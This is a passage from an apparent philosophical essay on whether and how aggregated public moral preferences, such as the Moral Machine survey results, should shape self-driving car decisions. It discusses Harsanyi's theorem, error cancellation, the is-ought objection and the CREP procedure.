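This is a reasonable case for a public procedure, but the last step is weak. An election is legitimate partly because voters know what they are deciding and can change their minds at the next one. Visitors to the Moral Machine website compared imaginary accidents and were not asked to program a car. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, argue that a policy's legitimacy in a liberal democracy depends on whether the public has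 a role in shaping it, for example by electing lawmakers. An unpopular law can therefore be legitimate. They still think public support counts in a policy's favour, though other reasons can outweigh it.

People also widely agree on some principles. The Moral Machine did not test whether visitors thought a car should spare their own ethnic group, but Savulescu and colleagues cite smaller studies in which many people favoured compatriots over foreigners and some discriminated by race. They think policymakers should ignore a preference for one's own ethnic group however strong it is. Noothigattu and colleagues could accept this and add a ban on that preference to their list of principles. But the principles would then determine which public preferences count, and would also have to be applied to preferences based on gender and profession, which Noothigattu and colleagues admit are contentious.

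The philosopher John Harris calls the Moral Machine work "useless" and thinks it outrageous to decide who dies by sampling people's preferences. Savulescu and colleagues reply that programmers have no accepted moral theory to use instead. Utilitarians would divert a runaway trolley from five people to one, some of their opponents think this is wrong, and a strict egalitarian might toss a coin to give all six an equal chance. Moral theories also rely on intuitions, so ignoring the public would leave the decision to the intuitions of a few philosophers, whose judgements also change with the order of the questions. This is a good reply to Harris, but it shows only that someone should listen to the public.

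### Whether moral mistakes cancel out

In *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017) offer a different reason for combining people's views. They suggest the combined view may be morally better than any individual's, for example because people's idiosyncratic mistakes cancel out.

To test this, assume that there is a correct weight on youth, and that each person's weight misses it by an error with two parts. One part is 0.2 and everyone shares it. The other varies independently from person to person, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The average of n people's weights then typically misses the correct weight by

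√(0.2² + 0.4²/n)

The error in the average is 0.45 for one person, 0.204 for 100 people and 0.200 for a million. Without the shared error, it would be 0.4, 0.04 and 0.0004. Averaging over many people removes almost all of the individual error but none of the shared error. A larger sample also narrows the confidence interval around the wrong number, so the result looks more trustworthy than it is.

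If the individual errors follow a bell curve, the average is still closer to the correct weight than about two thirds of individuals are, though nobody can tell which people make up the third who are closer. Majority votes can do worse when people share a prejudice. If 101 people vote independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If a common prejudice lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority is right about 2% of the time.

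People often make the same moral mistakes. Savulescu and colleagues point out that prejudices about women, race and heretics were once widespread, and in some cases almost universal. Weights fitted accurately to people's judgements at the time would have reproduced those prejudices.

Researchers can detect some shared errors. Conitzer and colleagues note that people can give consistently different answers to two descriptions of the same dilemma. If the facts are the same, the answers to at least one description must be unreliable, and a researcher can discover this without knowing which option is right. But an error that affects every description equally produces no inconsistency. If everyone shared the button respondent's weight of −1.6, the average would be the same whether that weight reflected a value or a bias.

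Conitzer and colleagues also hope that machine learning might identify general moral principles that people hadn't noticed. This use of a fitted model is more modest and safer, because people could examine a principle and reject it.

### Harsanyi's impartial observer

Harsanyi's argument doesn't require people's errors to cancel. He imagined someone choosing between two societies with an equal chance of being any of their n members. If U₁ to Uₙ are the members' utilities, her expected utility is

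(U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ)/n

A rational person would therefore choose the society with the higher average utility. Harsanyi regarded this as a moral judgement because the chooser can't favour herself.

Suppose a lifeboat can reach either one young person with 50 years to live or two old people with 10 years each, and that utility is proportional to years of life. The observer has an equal chance of being any of the three. She can expect 50/3 = 16.7 years if the boat goes to the young person and 20/3 = 6.7 if it goes to the old people, so she chooses the young person. Under the score at the beginning of the report, which valued youth at half a life, the boat would go to the old people.

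Harsanyi thought that impartial people would tend to have the same ethical preferences if they agreed on the facts, including how much each outcome matters to the people it affects. On this view, if two people give youth different weights, at least one of them is misinformed or not fully impartial. The average of their weights has no special standing, except perhaps as an estimate in which their errors might cancel.

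Harsanyi also gave a proof that doesn't mention an observer. It has three premises:

1. Each person's subjective preferences are consistent in the way that expected-utility theory requires.
2. So are the ethical preferences of the person making the moral judgement.
3. If at least one person prefers A to B and nobody prefers B to A, the ethical preferences also favour A.

It follows that her ethical score for any outcome is a weighted sum of everyone's utilities:

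W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ

where every a is positive. If she must also treat everyone alike, the a's are equal. This is the theorem that *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* uses to justify averaging fitted weights.

That use doesn't match Harsanyi's argument very well. The U's are subjective utilities, which represent what people want for their own lives and for those they care about. Weights fitted to moral judgements are meant to represent ethical preferences, so they correspond to W. The mathematics would still work with ethical preferences in place of the U's, but the third premise would then mean that a unanimous moral view is never wrong. This is much harder to accept than the claim that a change is good if it benefits someone and nobody objects.

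Some people may also count more than once. Suppose Ana cares equally about her own welfare and Cleo's, Ben cares equally about his own and Cleo's, and Cleo cares only about her own. Adding up their scores gives

(Ana + Cleo) + (Ben + Cleo) + Cleo = Ana + Ben + 3 × Cleo

so Cleo's welfare counts three times because she has friends.

The scale of utility also causes difficulties. Harsanyi measured utility by the risks people take. If a man pays $5 for a one-in-1,000 chance of winning $1,000, winning the prize must matter to him at least 1,000 times as much as losing the $5. Critics such as John Rawls objected that choices like this merely express an attitude to gambling. Harsanyi replied that the attitude has an explanation. The man might need $1,000 for a deposit on a car, for example. A logit model instead takes its scale from how consistently people answer.

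To compare different people's utilities, Harsanyi assumed that people react much alike once we allow for differences in taste, education and so on. He accepted that nobody can test this directly. An assumption of this kind could settle whether Ben cares twice as much as Ana or just answers with half the noise, but it would not come from the data.

Harsanyi didn't want to use people's actual preferences either. *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* gives the example of Ron, who has pneumonia and wants medicine B because he doesn't know that only medicine A will help. Ron's informed preference, the one he would have if he knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them, is for A. Harsanyi describes informed preferences as theoretical constructs that nobody can observe directly. He also excludes preferences that people have talked themselves into because they seem fashionable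 or sophisticated, and a survey about morality could easily pick up preferences of this kind.

Finally, Harsanyi excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice, even if a fully informed person would still have them. A fitted weight doesn't reveal these motives. Someone may spare executives rather than homeless people because she despises the homeless or because she thinks executives do more for others, and her weight on status could be the same in both cases. Harsanyi acknowledged that he knew of no satisfactory theory of which interests are legitimate.

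### From what people prefer to what one ought to do

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, object more generally that facts about what people prefer don't by themselves imply anything about what anyone ought to do. They compare drawing moral conclusions from preferences to arguing that dishonesty is ethical because few people are honest. Even if the premise is true, it contains no moral claim, so the moral conclusion doesn't follow from it.

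They apply this to the model that Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues fitted to Moral Machine answers. Using the model to summarise a region's preferences involves no fallacy. The difficulty arises if a designer treats it as a guide to how cars should behave. If a culture placed less value on members of a minority, cars designed this way would give those people less weight too. The designer could leave race out of the dilemmas, but that would be an ethical choice of her own, and the weights would no longer describe the culture accurately.

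An extra premise can make the argument valid, such as "machines ought to reflect observed human preferences and values". Kim, Donaldson and Hooker find this one unacceptable because most people cheat a little and whole societies have condoned slavery. Their examples refute a premise that allows no exceptions, but a more cautious one survives:

1. Nearly everyone, on reflection, endorses saving the larger group.
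2. If people endorse a policy on reflection, that is a reason to adopt it, unless it wrongs someone.
3. Saving the larger group wrongs nobody.
4. So there is a reason to adopt a policy of saving the larger group.

People already reason like this about elections. A vote count is only a fact, but together with the premise that the winner should govern, it gives the winner a right to office. Fitted weights can therefore still matter morally despite the objection, but someone has to defend the other premises, and the weights can't help with that. The philosopher John Taurek suggested tossing a coin when a rescuer can save either one person or five, because this gives everyone an equal chance. If he was right, it wrongs the one person to always save the five, even if nearly everyone endorses that policy.

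Kim, Donaldson and Hooker instead use people's opinions to predict behaviour. In some places, drivers consider it wrong to pull into moving traffic without waiting for a gap. In others, they expect it and make room. If drivers ought to do what has the best expected results, they should wait in the first kind of place and needn't in the second. A survey of what drivers consider acceptable would show which kind of place a driver is in. The argument works whether or not those opinions are morally correct, because they matter here for their effect on how other drivers will react.

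### Choice and commitment

People's choices may be poor evidence of what they endorse. In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. A woman acts out of sympathy if other people's suffering upsets her and helping them makes her feel better. She acts out of commitment if she helps because she thinks she should, even though she expects to be worse off.

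A fitted score gives a single ranking of the options, but a committed person may have several. A lifeboat volunteer may prefer staying in bed to going out in a storm, and also think it would be better to have the opposite preference. Sen proposed metarankings, or rankings of rankings, to represent this. According to *Rational Choice Theory, Commitment, and Toward a Rational Basis for Quitting Smoking*, commitment casts doubt on attempts to represent a person's economic behaviour as utility maximisation.

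A person who acts out of commitment, in Sen's sense, may choose what is worse for her. This is a serious problem for a researcher who wants to infer subjective utilities from choices. It is less of a problem for a researcher who wants ethical preferences, since committed choices are good evidence of them. But a record of choices doesn't show which ones people made out of commitment.

People can rank self-driving cars very differently when choosing one to buy than when judging how cars in general should behave. In a survey that Savulescu and colleagues cite, 76% of participants said they would prefer cars to save as many lives as possible. But when they rated their willingness to buy from 1 to 100, a car that protected them and their families scored 50 and one that would sacrifice them scored 19. Weights fitted to purchases would favour passengers, while weights fitted to opinions about cars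 in general would favour saving the most lives.

A researcher can misread even purely moral choices. Salonia (2024), in *A Foundation for Universalisation in Games*, models people who choose whatever would have the best consequences if everyone else did the same. Suppose ten villagers can each give a dollar to a lifeboat fund, and every dollar in the fund is worth 20 cents to each villager. A villager who gives a dollar loses 80 cents, and the other nine gain $1.80 between them. A researcher who assumes that she cares about the consequences of her own gift will infer that she values a dollar for other people at 44 cents or more (0.80/1.80). But she might give because she would get $2 back if everyone gave a dollar, in which case she may place no value on other people's money. The researcher could tell the difference by repeating the experiment with only one villager able to give.

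### Public attitudes as one input to deliberation

Savulescu and colleagues want public preferences to influence policy without deciding it. Their procedure adapts reflective equilibrium, a method associated with Rawls in which a person adjusts her general principles and her judgements about particular cases until they fit together. They call their version collective reflective equilibrium in practice (CREP). It starts from the public's judgements and doesn't try to settle which moral theory is correct:

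1. Researchers collect public preferences through surveys and, where feasible, citizens' juries.
2. They screen the results, removing answers that depend on wording, passing moods or obvious prejudice, and checking that the sample represents the population.
3. Policymakers, with help from ethicists, lawyers, scientists and members of the public, compare the remaining preferences with the leading moral theories.
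4. They reject any preference that all or most reasonable theories reject, however popular it is. Where the theories conflict, they give public preferences more influence.

Savulescu and colleagues try this for self-driving cars, using three theories. Their Kantian view follows the German government's ethics commission, which prohibited any distinction based on personal features. Utilitarians want the most well-being, and contractualists ask what people would choose without knowing who they would be.

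| Preference | Kantian | Utilitarian | Contractualist | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More lives over fewer | Against, if everyone must have an equal chance | For | For | Strong claim to shape policy |
| Young over old | Against | For | For, at least if the difference is large | More deliberation |
| Women over men | Against | Against | Against | Rejected |
| Non-disabled over disabled | Against | Depends on how disability affects well-being | Perhaps, if the disability is very severe | More evidence |

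The Moral Machine didn't cover disability, so the preference about disability comes from a study about which infants to save in intensive care. In that study, 107 of 109 participants would save five lives over one, and the other two would toss a coin. Participants also tended to prefer a coin toss if one infant would live to 40 and the other to 41.

The result on sex is weaker support for using theory to correct public opinion than it seems, because the public apparently agreed with the three theories. Nearly everyone in Bigman and Gray's study chose to treat men and women equally when they could. Savulescu and colleagues consider the Moral Machine's results robust, partly because pictures and written descriptions produced the same answers, but neither format let visitors choose equal treatment.

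Screening also requires moral judgement, which makes the procedure look circular. Savulescu and colleagues answer that researchers can detect a framing effect as a simple inconsistency, and that nobody needs a theory to dismiss a judgement that depends only on skin colour. This works for easy cases, but they acknowledge that people who regard disability as a mere difference would screen out the preference for non-disabled people as prejudice, while others would keep it for deliberation. They also concede that if moral intuitions turned out to be hopelessly unreliable, their procedure could provide political legitimacy but not moral justification.

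Another of their rules is to favour what people do over what they say. They report that fewer than 45% of pregnant women in surveys said they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but more than 90% of women who receive the diagnosis do. For self-driving cars, the same rule would favour what people buy over what they think is right, which would replace an ethical preference with a subjective one.

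Counting how many theories support a preference also has problems. Savulescu and colleagues cite evidence that people who choose without knowing who they will be often choose as a utilitarian would. If so, support from both utilitarianism and contractualism is weaker evidence than support from two independent theories. The count also depends on which theories policymakers include, and they might pick the ones that suit them. And Savulescu and colleagues don't explain how to handle a widespread preference that some theories support and others reject, such as the preference for the young.

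### Which arguments need exact weights

Harsanyi's argument is the hardest to support with data, because it requires everyone's informed preferences on a common scale. The argument that mistakes cancel out also requires identifiable weights. If people's answers are consistent with any weight on youth from zero to one life, the researcher needs a rule for picking a number in that range, and the rule may introduce the same error for everyone.

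The democratic argument does not require weights. People can vote on policies directly, and a voting rule may need only their rankings. Noothigattu and colleagues needed a common scale because they chose to average the weights. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker need facts about what people do and expect, but they do not derive their principles from those facts.

CREP depends mostly on the direction of a preference and how widely people share it. Policymakers can accept the number of lives as a factor and reject sex without knowing whether a weight is 0.4 or 0.8, as long as they know its sign. But if they accept both numbers and age, they still have to decide what the car should do when it must choose between one child and two pensioners. To follow public opinion on that, they would have to know how many old lives the public considers equal to one young life, and the signs of the weights don't determine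 that number.
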